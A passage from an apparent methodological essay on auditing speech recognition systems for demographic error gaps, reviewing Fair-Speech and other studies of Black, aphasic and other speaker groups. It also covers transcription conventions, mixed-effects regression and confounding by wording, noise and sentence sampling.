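In everyday use, people talk to speech software in their own words, and some of the errors come from those words. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African American users of voice technology keep a diary about it for two weeks. Seven had trouble sending or dictating messages, and three had trouble with particular names. One participant suspected that programmers had put in only common, "non-ethnic" names. Twenty-eight of the 30 said they had changed the way they talk to get better results, including one who spoke more clearly and avoided slang.

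Mengesha and colleagues recruited only people who already blamed errors on the way they speak, so these proportions don't describe Black users in general. But the participants complained about errors on friends' names, slang and everyday phrasing, which a script of standard sentences leaves out.

Even the best current systems are more accurate on read speech than on spontaneous speech. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts their WER at about 2% on read speech and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. An auditor who tests only read speech is therefore testing these systems where they are already most accurate.

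### Fair-Speech: commands in the speakers' own words

Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of voice-assistant commands, lets auditors compare groups on wording that the speakers chose. According to *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Meta paid 593 people in the US to record themselves on mobile devices. The speakers made up their own commands in response to broad prompts in seven areas, including music, calls and dictation. For example, they had to say how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends. This produced 26,471 recordings, about 45 per speaker, averaging just over seven seconds each. Veliche and colleagues decided against a script because people who read aloud pause in unnatural places and mispronounce names they don't know.

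The speakers reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, first language, education and income. The published results also have a heading "geographic variation", but the categories under it are income bands. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) lists geographic variation and socio-economic status as separate labels, but the page for Meta's *speech fairness dataset* lists no location label. So an auditor can't check whether region explains part of a gap, which was one of the objections to the 2020 study of Black and white speakers.

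Veliche and colleagues ran four recognisers on the corpus. The table shows raw WERs for the larger groups.

| Group | Meta, smaller model | Meta, larger model | Whisper small | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.2% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 9.5% |
| White | 6.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Hispanic | 7.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Asian | 6.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Native American | 7.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
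| Men | 12.1% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| Women | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| First language English | 9.5% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| Other first language | 7.5% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 3.8% |

Meta trained its smaller model on 29,800 hours of transcribed video and its larger one on more than two million hours, most of which other models had transcribed. The gap in error rate between Black and white speakers is 7.9 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one. However, in a statistical model that accounts for differences between speakers, the larger model's estimated error rate for Black speakers is still about twice that for white speakers.

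Men have roughly twice the error rate of women with three of the four systems, and both Whisper models do better on people whose first language isn't English. These odd results probably reflect who is in the corpus. Black speakers supplied 30% of the recordings, and far more of theirs came from men than from women. Herron and colleagues found no reliable gender gap when they compared men and women who were alike in ethnicity and the other recorded characteristics. Ginjala and colleagues point out that the native English speakers in the corpus are disproportionately Black and Native American.

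The reference transcripts also contain errors. Transcribers worked on each recording until three of them agreed, and Meta's linguists settled the 10% that never reached agreement. A final check of 200 transcripts found an error rate of 1.47%. That hardly matters for a system that gets 17% of words wrong, but it is about half of the best recent system's 2.8% error rate for white speakers.

According to Meta, the transcribers were outside the US and flagged unintelligible audio instead of transcribing it. If they found AAVE harder to follow than other varieties of English, the most difficult recordings of Black speakers have no transcript, and the measured gap is smaller than the true gap.

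### A mistaken description and its consequences

The speakers in Fair-Speech used their own words. Veliche and colleagues write that participants "provided their own audio commands", Meta's dataset page describes the commands as "unscripted", and Herron and colleagues describe the participants as "speaking (not reading)". The release announcement, Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023), gives the same account. Ginjala and colleagues mistakenly write that the speakers "all read the *same prompted sentences*", and conclude from this that any differences in WER come from acoustic or model factors. The word "prompt" may have caused the confusion, since it can mean either a text to read out or a question to answer.

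Comparing groups on different recordings undermines the claim that the gaps are acoustic. When Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes 5.7 more errors per hundred words on Black speakers than on white speakers, some of the extra errors may come from grammar, song titles or friends' names, but nobody has measured how many.

Ginjala and colleagues found almost no difference between men and women on Common Voice, where the WER for one gender was at most 1.12 times the WER for the other. On Fair-Speech, it was up to 2.42 times as high. The large number of recordings from Black men in Fair-Speech is a more likely explanation than the one they suggest, which is that its controlled prompts revealed acoustic differences that Common Voice's varied sentences had hidden. Their explanation is undermined by how the recordings were made, because people read from a text for Common Voice but chose their own words for Fair-Speech.

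The measured error rates are valid regardless of where the speakers' words came from. Black speakers had the highest WER with all nine systems that Ginjala and colleagues tested. The table gives results for five of these systems.

| System | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
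| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 7.4% |

Comparisons between systems also remain valid in principle, because every system transcribed the same recordings. Ginjala and colleagues tested whether recognisers built on large language models perform worse for Black speakers and found no sign that they do. The true design of the corpus makes this a better test than they realised. A language model trained on standard English is most likely to cause errors when people use dialect grammar, and a shared script would have contained little dialect grammar.

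The Whisper figures need more caution. Both teams tested the small Whisper model on Fair-Speech and found similar error rates for Black speakers (17.0% and 18.6%) but very different ones for white speakers (4.5% and 10.5%), so the gap is 12.5 points in one paper and 8.1 in the other. Ginjala and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9.1 to 11.6% for white speakers with this model, against 2.8 to 3.3% with the smaller Qwen3 model. The wide interval suggests that a small number of recordings with very many errors raised the average. Whisper inserted few extra words for these speakers, so most of the errors must be missing or wrong words. Software that cut long recordings short would produce this pattern, but the cause is unknown. Until someone finds it, the nearly equal error rates for Black and white speakers with Whisper large-v3 are weak evidence that larger Whisper models are fairer.

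Current systems also show gaps between speaker groups in languages other than English. *Vimarsha* (2026) tests four systems on Indian languages. Google's Gemini Pro had a WER of nearly 39% on conversation and 22% on read speech. Its error rate was also more than 5 percentage points higher for speakers with no schooling than for graduates. This gap was largely absent in the other three systems. If it arose only because the less educated speakers said harder things or used worse microphones, the other systems should have made more errors on their speech too.

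### The Pacific Northwest study

Scott and colleagues compared four ethnic groups from Washington State, with recordings from the Pacific Northwest English corpus. They used only the word-list task, in which speakers say a set of chosen words in the frame "write ___ today". Their study is therefore a same-sentence comparison, and its results belong with those for read speech. The corpus also includes long interviews, about nine hours of natural speech, but they left these out because they lacked the detailed phonetic annotation the study needed.

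The team tested four commercial systems in 2022 on 16 speakers, two men and two women from each group.

| System | Caucasian American | African American | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

The gap between African American and Caucasian American speakers is 5 points on average, 10 for Apple and Google, and zero for IBM. As *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises it, an earlier study of the region ranked the four groups in the same order. With four people in a group, though, raising one person's WER by 20 points raises the group's mean by 5 points, as much as the average gap.

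The gap can't come from geography or topic, because all the speakers live in one region and said the same words under similar recording conditions. Scott and colleagues also conclude that pronunciation, rather than vocabulary or grammar, drives the bias. Their design can't support that comparison, because everyone used the same frame, so vocabulary and grammar couldn't contribute to the gap.

They also single out two vowel patterns, one of which is whether a speaker pronounces "cot" and "caught" differently, but the evidence for these is thin. With Apple's system, the two patterns and a third feature, shortened consonant clusters, coincided with at most 13 of the 1,854 errors on African American speech.

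The frame may also make the task unusually hard. Each sentence has three words, so one mistake gives a WER of 33%, and "write" and "today" don't help the recogniser choose between "cot" and "caught". But Scott and colleagues expect the interviews to be richer in dialect pronunciations, and think the word list may understate the errors in spontaneous speech.

### Patients talking to nurses

Real conversations pose problems that scripts and voice commands don't. For *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) recorded nurses and patients during home visits in New York City, with a small microphone clipped to each person's clothes. They had recordings of 35 Black and white patients but transcribed only the ten longest, five from each group, after checking for low background noise. The error rates come from 860 utterances by these ten patients.

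| System | Median WER, Black patients | Median WER, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe | 50% | 33% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 54% | 37% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 75% | 72% |

These rates are far higher than those on Fair-Speech, partly because the software also had to identify who was speaking. Amazon's general system had an average WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. Zolnoori and colleagues attribute this mainly to words that the system recognised correctly but assigned to the wrong person. These errors affect anyone who relies on the transcript, so they belong in the audit, but they are weak evidence of how well the software recognises speech.

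Short replies don't obviously explain the racial gap, since patients in both groups averaged about 13 words per utterance. Individual differences might explain it, because one patient had a disease of the blood vessels in the brain and two had chronic lung disease, and conditions like these can affect speech. With five people in each group, one or two of them could account for much of the 17-point gap. The gap is close to the 16-point average in the larger 2020 study, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

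### Topic, names and recording conditions

When wording differs between groups, an auditor has to check what else differs. In *Vimarsha*, the most accurate system had a WER of 4.6% in one district of Gujarat and 54.9% in one district of Karnataka. People in the two states mostly speak different languages, and the main language of Karnataka has longer and more complex words. WER counts a whole word as wrong even if the system misses only one ending, so some of the difference may come from counting errors by word.

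Within one language, the more common worry is that groups talk about different topics. Fair-Speech limits this by giving everyone prompts from the same seven areas. Herron and colleagues also checked vocabulary, by counting the words in each transcript that weren't in an English dictionary. The share of such words varied little between the larger groups, and the groups with the most errors weren't always those with the highest share. Unusual vocabulary therefore probably doesn't explain most of the racial gap. Grammar is still a possible explanation, because a dictionary check can't detect grammatical differences in phrases like "she happy", where every word is in the dictionary.

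Errors on names are worth counting separately. In the home visits, Amazon's general system got 28 of 52 ordinary names wrong, such as those of people and places, and 13 of 21 medical names, such as "Xanax". The medical version got 33 of the ordinary names and 10 of the medical names wrong. Both systems made more errors on names spoken by white patients than on those spoken by Black patients, the reverse of the overall gap, so names can't have caused that gap. Names might cause a gap in other data, as the complaints in the diary study suggest. An auditor can check by scoring the transcripts once with the names and once without.

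Recording quality is easier to check than topic because software can measure it. Herron and colleagues removed every Fair-Speech recording in which the voice was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise, and Black speakers still had the highest error rates. This rules out loud background noise as the main cause of their higher error rates, but it doesn't rule out other differences between phones and rooms.

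In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder that results from brain damage, and 216 people without it. The speakers did tasks such as retelling a story or describing a picture, so they covered similar topics in different words. Six commercial services, tested in October 2023, had WERs 6 to 10 percentage points higher for the speakers with aphasia. Rev AI, the most accurate, had a WER of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the others.

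Mei and colleagues also found that WER rose by about 0.2 points for each additional percentage point of a recording that contained no speech. Background noise had a much smaller effect. They treat the silences as a confounder, but aphasia itself causes long pauses, so the silences are partly a mediator. Adjusting for them therefore removes some of the disadvantage that the audit is meant to measure.

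### Transcription conventions

Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct transcript of unscripted speech. If a person says "um I I want the the red one", a verbatim reference has all eight words, while a cleaned-up one has five, "I want the red one". A recogniser that writes down every word has a WER of 0% against the verbatim reference and 60% against the clean one, because its three extra words count as insertions. A recogniser that omits the "um" and the repeated words has a WER of 37.5% against the verbatim reference and 0% against the clean one.

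Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, measured this effect on nearly nine hours of interviews with 30 people with aphasia and 29 without. Trained transcribers produced three references for the same audio. The verbatim reference kept everything, the clean one left out hesitations and false starts, and the legal one followed legal practice, which keeps phrases such as "I think" but corrects slips. The same output from one version of Rev AI's recogniser had a WER of 9.81% against the verbatim reference, 10.46% against the legal one and 17.38% against the clean one. Most of the increase came from insertions, which rose from 2.18% to 12.26%.

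The convention also changes the gap between groups, because people with aphasia hesitate and restart more often. The table compares speakers without aphasia and speakers with non-fluent aphasia, which makes it hard to produce words. The gaps are calculated from the published rates.

| Recogniser's output | Reference | WER, no aphasia | WER, non-fluent aphasia | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
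| Verbatim (Rev AI v2) | Verbatim | 4.0% | 17.5% | 13.5 |
| Verbatim (Rev AI v2) | Clean | 8.8% | 30.4% | 21.7 |
| Clean (Rev AI v3) | Verbatim | 11.8% | 35.4% | 23.6 |
| Clean (Rev AI v3) | Clean | 7.8% | 21.6% | 13.8 |

When the output and the reference follow the same convention, the gap is about 14 points for either style. A mismatch adds 8 to 10 points that don't reflect recognition accuracy. The 14-point gap is the better estimate of the recognition problem, and it is still serious.

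Auditors can reduce the mismatch by cleaning the reference and the output in the same way before scoring. Mei and colleagues tried five levels of cleaning, from none to the removal of fillers, word fragments, repeated words and repeated phrases. The average WER for speakers with aphasia changed by less than 2 points, probably because they cleaned both texts. Even so, the level of cleaning could change how systems ranked. Whisper did better than Amazon with little cleaning but worse with the most.

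The home-visit study is more exposed to this problem. Its reference transcripts kept every "um" and repetition because these can be signs of cognitive impairment. Outside transcription services had an error rate of 14% against that reference, partly because they leave such words out. Black patients said "um" more, white patients said "oh" and "uh" more, and Amazon's systems made more errors on the Black patients' fillers. Some of the racial gap may therefore come from fillers, which many users would prefer to leave out of a transcript.

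Choi and colleagues argue that a clean reference is unfair to people with aphasia because it treats meaningful features of their speech as errors. They recommend reporting the range of WERs across all legitimate transcription conventions. But when Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which style they wanted, all six chose the cleanest because it came closest to what they had meant to say. Some were open to fuller transcripts for tracking progress in speech therapy. This is a small sample, but the answers suggest that the choice of reference should depend on what the transcript is for.

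The same issue is harder to correct when it involves dialect. Choi and colleagues cite research on African American English in which transcribers' choices of style changed the measured error rates more than the choice of recogniser did. A program can delete every "um" from two texts, but if a transcriber has written "she's happy" for "she happy", no program can detect the error from the text alone, so someone has to listen to the recording again.

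## Statistical adjustment and sample size

When groups say different things, an auditor can try to adjust for the wording in the analysis. The auditor uses a regression model to estimate how features of a sentence affect errors, then compares the groups as if they had said similar things. If this works, the auditor can use recordings of people's own speech and still find out how much of a gap comes from pronunciation.

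### A regression model for error counts

*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, a paper from Facebook, proposes a mixed-effects Poisson regression. The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at a given average rate, such as the calls a helpline gets in an hour. In this model the events are recognition errors. If $C_{ij}$ is the number of errors in utterance $j$ from speaker $i$, then

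$$C_{ij} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}) \qquad\qquad \log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{g(i)} + r_i + \theta^{\top} x_{ij}$$

- $\lambda_{ij}$ is the number of errors the model expects in the utterance.
- $N_{ij}$ is the number of words in the reference transcript. Including it makes the expected errors proportional to length, so the rest of the formula describes a WER.
- $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the effect of the speaker's group. The WER ratio between groups B and A is $\exp(\mu_B - \mu_A)$.
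- $r_i$ is a random effect for the speaker, which allows some people to have more errors than others in their group. The model treats these effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates its standard deviation, $\sigma$.
- $x_{ij}$ holds anything else the auditor has measured, such as age, noise or features of the wording, and $\theta$ holds the coefficients.

Because the formula adds logarithms, each effect multiplies the error rate. If a typical speaker in group A has a WER of 5%, the expected number of errors in a ten-word utterance is 0.5. If $\mu_B - \mu_A$ is log 2, the expected number for a typical speaker in group B is 1. For a speaker in B with $r_i = 0.4$, it is about 1.5 times the number for a typical speaker in B.

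The paper uses a Poisson model because a recogniser that inserts words can make more errors than there are spoken words, which a binomial model doesn't allow. Regression also keeps all the data, whereas matching, which the 2020 study of Black and white speakers used to balance age and gender, discards every recording without a match.

In a simple case, regression can recover the same-sentence result even when the two groups share no sentences. In the earlier example, group B had twice group A's error rate on both easy and hard sentences but also said more hard ones, so the ratio of their error rates on their own speech was 2.7. An auditor who adds a covariate marking the hard sentences to the regression will get a ratio of 2.

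This adjustment works because the auditor knows which sentences are hard, and because hard sentences multiply both groups' errors by the same factor. If B's error rate on hard sentences were 15% instead of 20%, it would be 2 times A's on easy sentences but 1.5 times A's on hard ones. The regression would give a single ratio of about 1.75 unless the auditor added a term that let the effect of hard sentences differ between groups.

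### Sentence embeddings as a control for wording

Real sentences aren't labelled as easy or hard, so the Facebook paper describes each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text. The program fastText gives every word 300 numbers, which are similar for words used in similar contexts. Averaging each number over the words in the reference transcript gives 300 covariates for the regression.

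An averaged embedding ignores word order and changes little when a speaker omits a short, common word such as "is", so it is likely to capture topic better than grammar. If "she happy" causes more errors than "she is happy", the regression may leave much of that effect in the group term, and an auditor would mistake it for an effect of pronunciation.

Coding particular features of grammar, as Mojarad and Tang did for the missing "is" or "are", avoids this problem but covers only the features someone thought to look for. Adjustment also depends on what the collectors of a corpus recorded. Mojarad and Tang used CORAAL, which has eight components. Only three include the speakers' social class, so nobody can adjust for class across the whole corpus, and each component defines its age groups separately.

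Adjustment also requires some overlap in the wording the groups use. If only group B uses a construction, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how the recogniser would handle it from group A. Where the wording is a mediator, such as dialect grammar, a perfect adjustment would remove errors that auditors may want to count.

### False positives in simulated audits

*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* tests the method on simulated audits in which a recogniser is equally accurate for two groups. Each group has 5,000 ten-word utterances and a WER of about 5%. Any statistically significant gap is therefore a false positive, which a sound method should produce in about 5% of audits.

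In one simulation, some utterances have an extra feature, such as background noise, that raises expected errors by about 11%. The feature has the same effect on both groups but is more common in one. The raw method divides one group's pooled WER by the other's and gets a 95% interval from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. The regression includes the feature as a covariate. Each row of the table summarises 1,000 simulated audits.

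| Utterances with the feature (group 1 / group 2) | Average raw WER ratio | False positives, raw | False positives, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.000 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 60% / 40% | 1.021 | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| 70% / 30% | 1.041 | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% / 10% | 1.084 | 83.3% | 5.1% |

Even in the last row, the confounder changes the WER ratio by only 8%. With the raw method, 83.3% of audits find a gap because 10,000 utterances are enough to detect such a small difference. A larger test set would make this mistake more common because it would narrow the interval around the wrong ratio.

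The other simulation has no confounder, but speakers within each group differ in their error rates. With a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, a speaker one standard deviation above the typical speaker has about 49% more errors.

| Speakers per group | Standard deviation between speakers | False positives, raw | False positives, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
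| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

Here the average raw ratio stays at 1.0, so the estimate is unbiased, but its interval is too narrow. With 100 speakers, each supplies 50 utterances, and the raw method treats those 50 as independent. An auditor who doesn't want to fit a regression can get a wider, more accurate interval by resampling whole speakers in the bootstrap.

The regression did well partly because the simulated data came from the same formula that it fits, and because it included the confounder as a covariate. Real errors fit that formula less closely. In the Whisper output described earlier, a repetition loop produced twelve errors on a ten-word sentence. If the expected number is 0.5, the Poisson distribution gives twelve errors a probability of about three in ten trillion. According to the paper, real counts often vary more than a Poisson model allows.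 Random effects for speakers account for some of the extra variation, but not for bursts of errors within single utterances, so the intervals can still be too narrow.

### A gender gap that reverses

The paper then compares men and women in two test sets from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, and in a set of voice commands. The table gives men's WER divided by women's, with 95% intervals.

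| Test set | Speakers | Raw ratio | Regression | Regression with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |
| LibriSpeech, other | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) | 1.19 (0.87–1.64) |
| Voice commands | 95 | 1.08 (0.99–1.20) | 1.15 (0.78–1.72) | not given |

Men get significantly better transcripts in one LibriSpeech test set and significantly worse ones in the other when measured by the raw method. The regression barely changes the ratios but widens the intervals so that both include 1. Each test set has only about 20 men and 20 women, so either result could come from the particular people in it. The voice commands show the effect of having few speakers more clearly, because nearly 18,000 utterances from 95 people still give an interval from 0.78 to 1.72.

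The intervals are too wide to conclude that transcripts are equally accurate for men and women. On the second LibriSpeech set, the data are compatible with men having 76% more errors than women.

LibriSpeech is well suited to adjusting for wording because its speakers read from books and didn't choose the words. If the men happened to read harder books, text difficulty would confound the comparison. Adding the embeddings moves both ratios closer to 1, which suggests that the books explain part of the difference. The paper's claim that acoustic characteristics also "appear to contribute" to the gap on the second set has weak support, because the interval runs from 0.87 to 1.64, which includes 1.

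Each reader's utterances come from one book or a few, so the embedding partly identifies the reader. With 300 covariates and about 40 speakers, the regression could attribute the effect of a person's voice to the book's vocabulary.

### Raw and modelled gaps on Fair-Speech

Veliche and colleagues applied the same kind of regression to the errors of Meta's larger recogniser on Fair-Speech, in which speakers made up their own voice commands. The raw ratios in the table are not in their paper and come from dividing its published error rates. Some of the modelled ratios are inverted so that every row reads in the direction shown.

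| Comparison | Raw ratio, larger recogniser | Modelled ratio, larger recogniser | Raw ratio, smaller recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white | 1.22 | 1.96 (1.75–2.22) | 2.26 |
| Black / Hispanic | 0.96 | 1.85 (1.61–2.13) | 1.85 |
| Native American / white | 1.02 | 1.47 (1.25–1.72) | 1.14 |
| Men / women | 1.51 | 1.39 (1.26–1.53) | 1.78 |
| Other first language / English | 1.01 | 0.82 (0.71–0.94) | 0.79 |

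For the same recogniser and recordings, Black speakers have 22% more errors than white speakers by one calculation and 96% more by the other. Hispanic speakers have the highest error rate in the raw figures, slightly above Black speakers, but the regression gives Black speakers almost twice the Hispanic error rate. People whose first language isn't English have a similar error rate to native speakers in the raw figures and a significantly lower one in the regression.

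One possible reason the raw and regression results differ is that the two methods weight speakers differently. The raw WER pools all the words, so a few speakers with very high error rates can raise a group's rate, while the regression compares typical speakers. If a few white and Hispanic speakers had very poor recordings, the raw ratio would understate how much worse a typical Black speaker fares. Error rates for individual speakers would show whether this happened, but the published tables give only group totals.

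Someone may also have run the regression on the wrong recogniser's output. For four of the five comparisons, the modelled ratio is closer to the smaller recogniser's raw ratio than to the larger one's, and for Black and Hispanic speakers it matches the smaller one's to two decimal places. But the ratio for men and women is closer to the larger recogniser's, and the ratio for Native American speakers is well above both raw ratios.

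Unreported covariates are a less likely explanation. The paper's general formula allows for them, but Veliche and colleagues mention only demographic group and speaker. If they had adjusted for gender, the Black/white ratio would probably have fallen, because Black men supplied far more recordings than Black women and men had more errors.

At least one of the modelled ratios also looks like a misprint. The medium-income group has 1.2 times the error rate of the low-income group, and the high-income group has 0.72 times that of the medium-income group. The high-income group should therefore have about 0.86 times the low-income rate, but the table gives 1.14. The inverse of 1.14 is 0.88, which would fit. The age ratios are consistent with one another, as are the ethnicity ratios.

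Until someone repeats the analysis, neither 1.22 nor 1.96 is a safe summary of the racial gap for this recogniser. The regression, as described, has no term for wording, so the higher figure does not isolate the effect of pronunciation. Veliche and colleagues cite earlier research for their claim that the racial gap comes from pronunciation and not from grammar, and do not test it with their own model.

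### Comparing speakers who differ in one respect

An auditor can compare only people who are alike in every recorded respect but one, instead of fitting a regression. Herron and colleagues made this comparison with Fair-Speech, using the medium-sized Whisper model and two recognisers from the older wav2vec 2.0 family.

Herron and colleagues became suspicious of the raw results because speakers aged 31 to 45 had more errors than both younger and older adults, although voices change little in middle age. They treat such a gap as a warning that the groups differ in some other way. Any audit can make this check with little effort. If a gap appears where none is expected, the comparisons that matter may be wrong too.

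They then divided the speakers into subgroups by gender, age, ethnicity, income and first language combined, and compared subgroups that differed in only one of these traits. The gaps between men and women and between age groups were no longer statistically significant when averaged over all these comparisons. The gap between Black and white speakers remained. Black speakers had higher error rates than the average of otherwise similar groups, and white speakers had lower ones.

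The analysis also explains why native English speakers had higher error rates overall than people with other first languages. When Herron and colleagues split native speakers by ethnicity, Black native speakers had the highest error rates with all three recognisers, and the other native speakers had about the same error rates as people with other first languages. Many of the native speakers in the corpus are Black, which raises the overall error rate for native speakers. A regression that included ethnicity might therefore move the modelled ratio of 0.82 closer to 1.

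Dividing people so finely leaves few in each subgroup. The categories that Veliche and colleagues published (two genders, four age bands, seven ethnic groups, three income bands and English or another first language) produce 336 combinations for 593 speakers. The lack of an overall gender gap could therefore partly reflect a lack of data. Women had much higher error rates than men in some subgroups and much lower rates in others. Whisper performed worst on a subgroup of Native Hawaiians, although it performed much better on Native Hawaiians as a whole than on Black speakers. Herron and colleagues warn that when an auditor searches hundreds of tiny subgroups for the worst one, chance alone will produce some extreme results.

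The finding about Black and white speakers is better supported, since it appeared with three recognisers and across many subgroups. But the comparison matches speakers by personal characteristics rather than the words they say, so differences in grammar could still contribute to the error gap.

### Adjusting for background noise

In another study, adjustment made the gaps larger. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) examined how shrinking a recogniser to fit on a phone affects fairness. Removing half the connections in the largest Whisper model, for example, raised the WER on Fair-Speech by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers.

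To check whether recording quality explained the gaps, they estimated how loud each voice was relative to the background noise. They fitted a straight line relating this to WER, removed its effect and compared the ethnic groups again. In all 34 combinations of model and compression setting, the differences between groups remained significant and the ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups rose. The average increase was 15.0%, with a range of 4.7% to 32.3%.

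If noise caused the disparity, adjusting for it should have narrowed the gap. The increase could mean that the worst-served speakers recorded in quieter places than the best-served ones, which would have hidden part of the gap. But the change may be small in absolute terms. With the uncompressed large Whisper model, Black speakers had a WER of 9.8% and Asian speakers 3.3%. Lowering the Asian figure by about 0.4 points would raise the ratio by 15%.

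Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that their noise measure misses echo and distortion. This matters because an echoing room more than doubled the error rate on read English in the controlled tests described earlier. They again call Fair-Speech a read corpus, but this doesn't affect the noise adjustment. The adjustment, together with the results Herron and colleagues got after removing noisy recordings, makes ordinary background noise an unlikely cause of the racial gap.

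None of these three analyses of Fair-Speech adjusts for wording. When speakers use their own words, statistical adjustment could in principle control for differences in wording, as a shared script does by design. But the published attempts control for the speaker, the speaker's other characteristics or the noise. The only real test of embeddings used audiobooks and had too few readers to detect a moderate error gap.

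### Sentences as a sample

The Facebook model includes a random effect for speakers but none for sentences. Psychologists who study language have argued about such omissions since 1973, when Herbert Clark pointed out that experimenters sample words and sentences just as they sample people. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises his argument that every sentence has its own peculiarities, so responses to the same sentence are not independent, and a result that holds for one list of sentences may fail with another. When Clark wrote, researchers usually allowed for variation between participants but treated the list as if it were the whole language.

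Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests allowing for variation only between participants, or only between items, could exceed the intended false-positive rate at least tenfold in extreme cases. An intended rate of 5% would then become 50% or more. Clark's paper led journals and researchers in the field to expect evidence that a result would hold for other materials. Mixed models can now account for both kinds of variation at once.

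The Speech Accent Archive has over 3,000 recordings of a single 69-word passage. A speech recognition audit that uses the archive has enough speakers to provide good evidence about errors on that passage, but one passage provides little evidence about errors on other English text.

Clark's point holds in most audits, even though auditors rarely draw sentences at random, because people want to know about sentences that aren't on the list. It doesn't apply if a product only ever has to recognise twenty fixed commands, since a test of those twenty has no larger language to generalise to. CARB is another exception. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, a tutorial for psychologists, describes stimuli as "only a random sample of the stimuli we could have presented", but many of CARB's answers were deliberately picked because recognisers had got them wrong. No random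 effect can turn such a list into evidence about everyday speech.

### What identical sentences do for precision

Having both groups say the same sentences removes one source of chance variation. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out the precision of experiments that sample both people and materials. Applied to an audit, and leaving out the random scatter of individual recordings, their formulas give these standard errors for the absolute gap:

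$$\text{SE}_{\text{separate lists}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_S^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_T^2}{m}} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{same list}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_S^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{m}}$$

Each group has $n$ speakers, and each list has $m$ sentences. The standard deviation of WER is $\sigma_S$ between speakers and $\sigma_T$ between sentences, and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the gap between sentences. If the groups read separate lists, one may get harder sentences by chance. A shared list avoids this because a hard sentence raises both groups' error rates, so its effect cancels out of the gap unless the sentence is harder for one group than for the other.

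Suppose error rates vary by 15 percentage points between speakers and 10 between sentences, and each group has 35 speakers. The table gives the gap's standard error in percentage points.

| Design | 5 sentences | 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Each group has its own list | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Same list, and the gap is equal on every sentence | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Same list, and the gap varies by 10 points between sentences | 5.7 | 3.9 |
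| Each speaker says different sentences | 3.7 | 3.6 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If each group has its own list of five sentences, a measured gap of 10 points would have an interval of about −4 to 24. Using the same five sentences for both groups narrows it to between 3 and 17, if the same sentences are hard for both. With 50 sentences the benefit is much smaller, because chance differences in difficulty between the lists have already largely averaged out.

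When every speaker says something different, as in Fair-Speech, switching to identical sentences would add almost no precision. Even with five sentences each, the 35 speakers in a group say 175 sentences in total, so the easy and hard ones balance out. Any systematic difference in what the groups say remains, and collecting more recordings doesn't reduce it. Removing that difference is the main statistical reason to have every speaker read the same script.

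The assumption that the groups find the same sentences hard is doubtful. Consonant clusters are harder for some language learners than for native speakers, and in the worked example the gap was 4 points on easy sentences and 10 on hard ones.

If the gap varies between sentences, recruiting more speakers helps only up to a point. With five shared sentences and a gap whose standard deviation across sentences is 10 points, the standard error can't fall below about 4.5 points, however many people read the sentences. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, make the general point that the sample of stimuli limits the power an experiment can reach.

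An auditor who has a shared script can build this into the regression by adding two terms for each sentence $j$:

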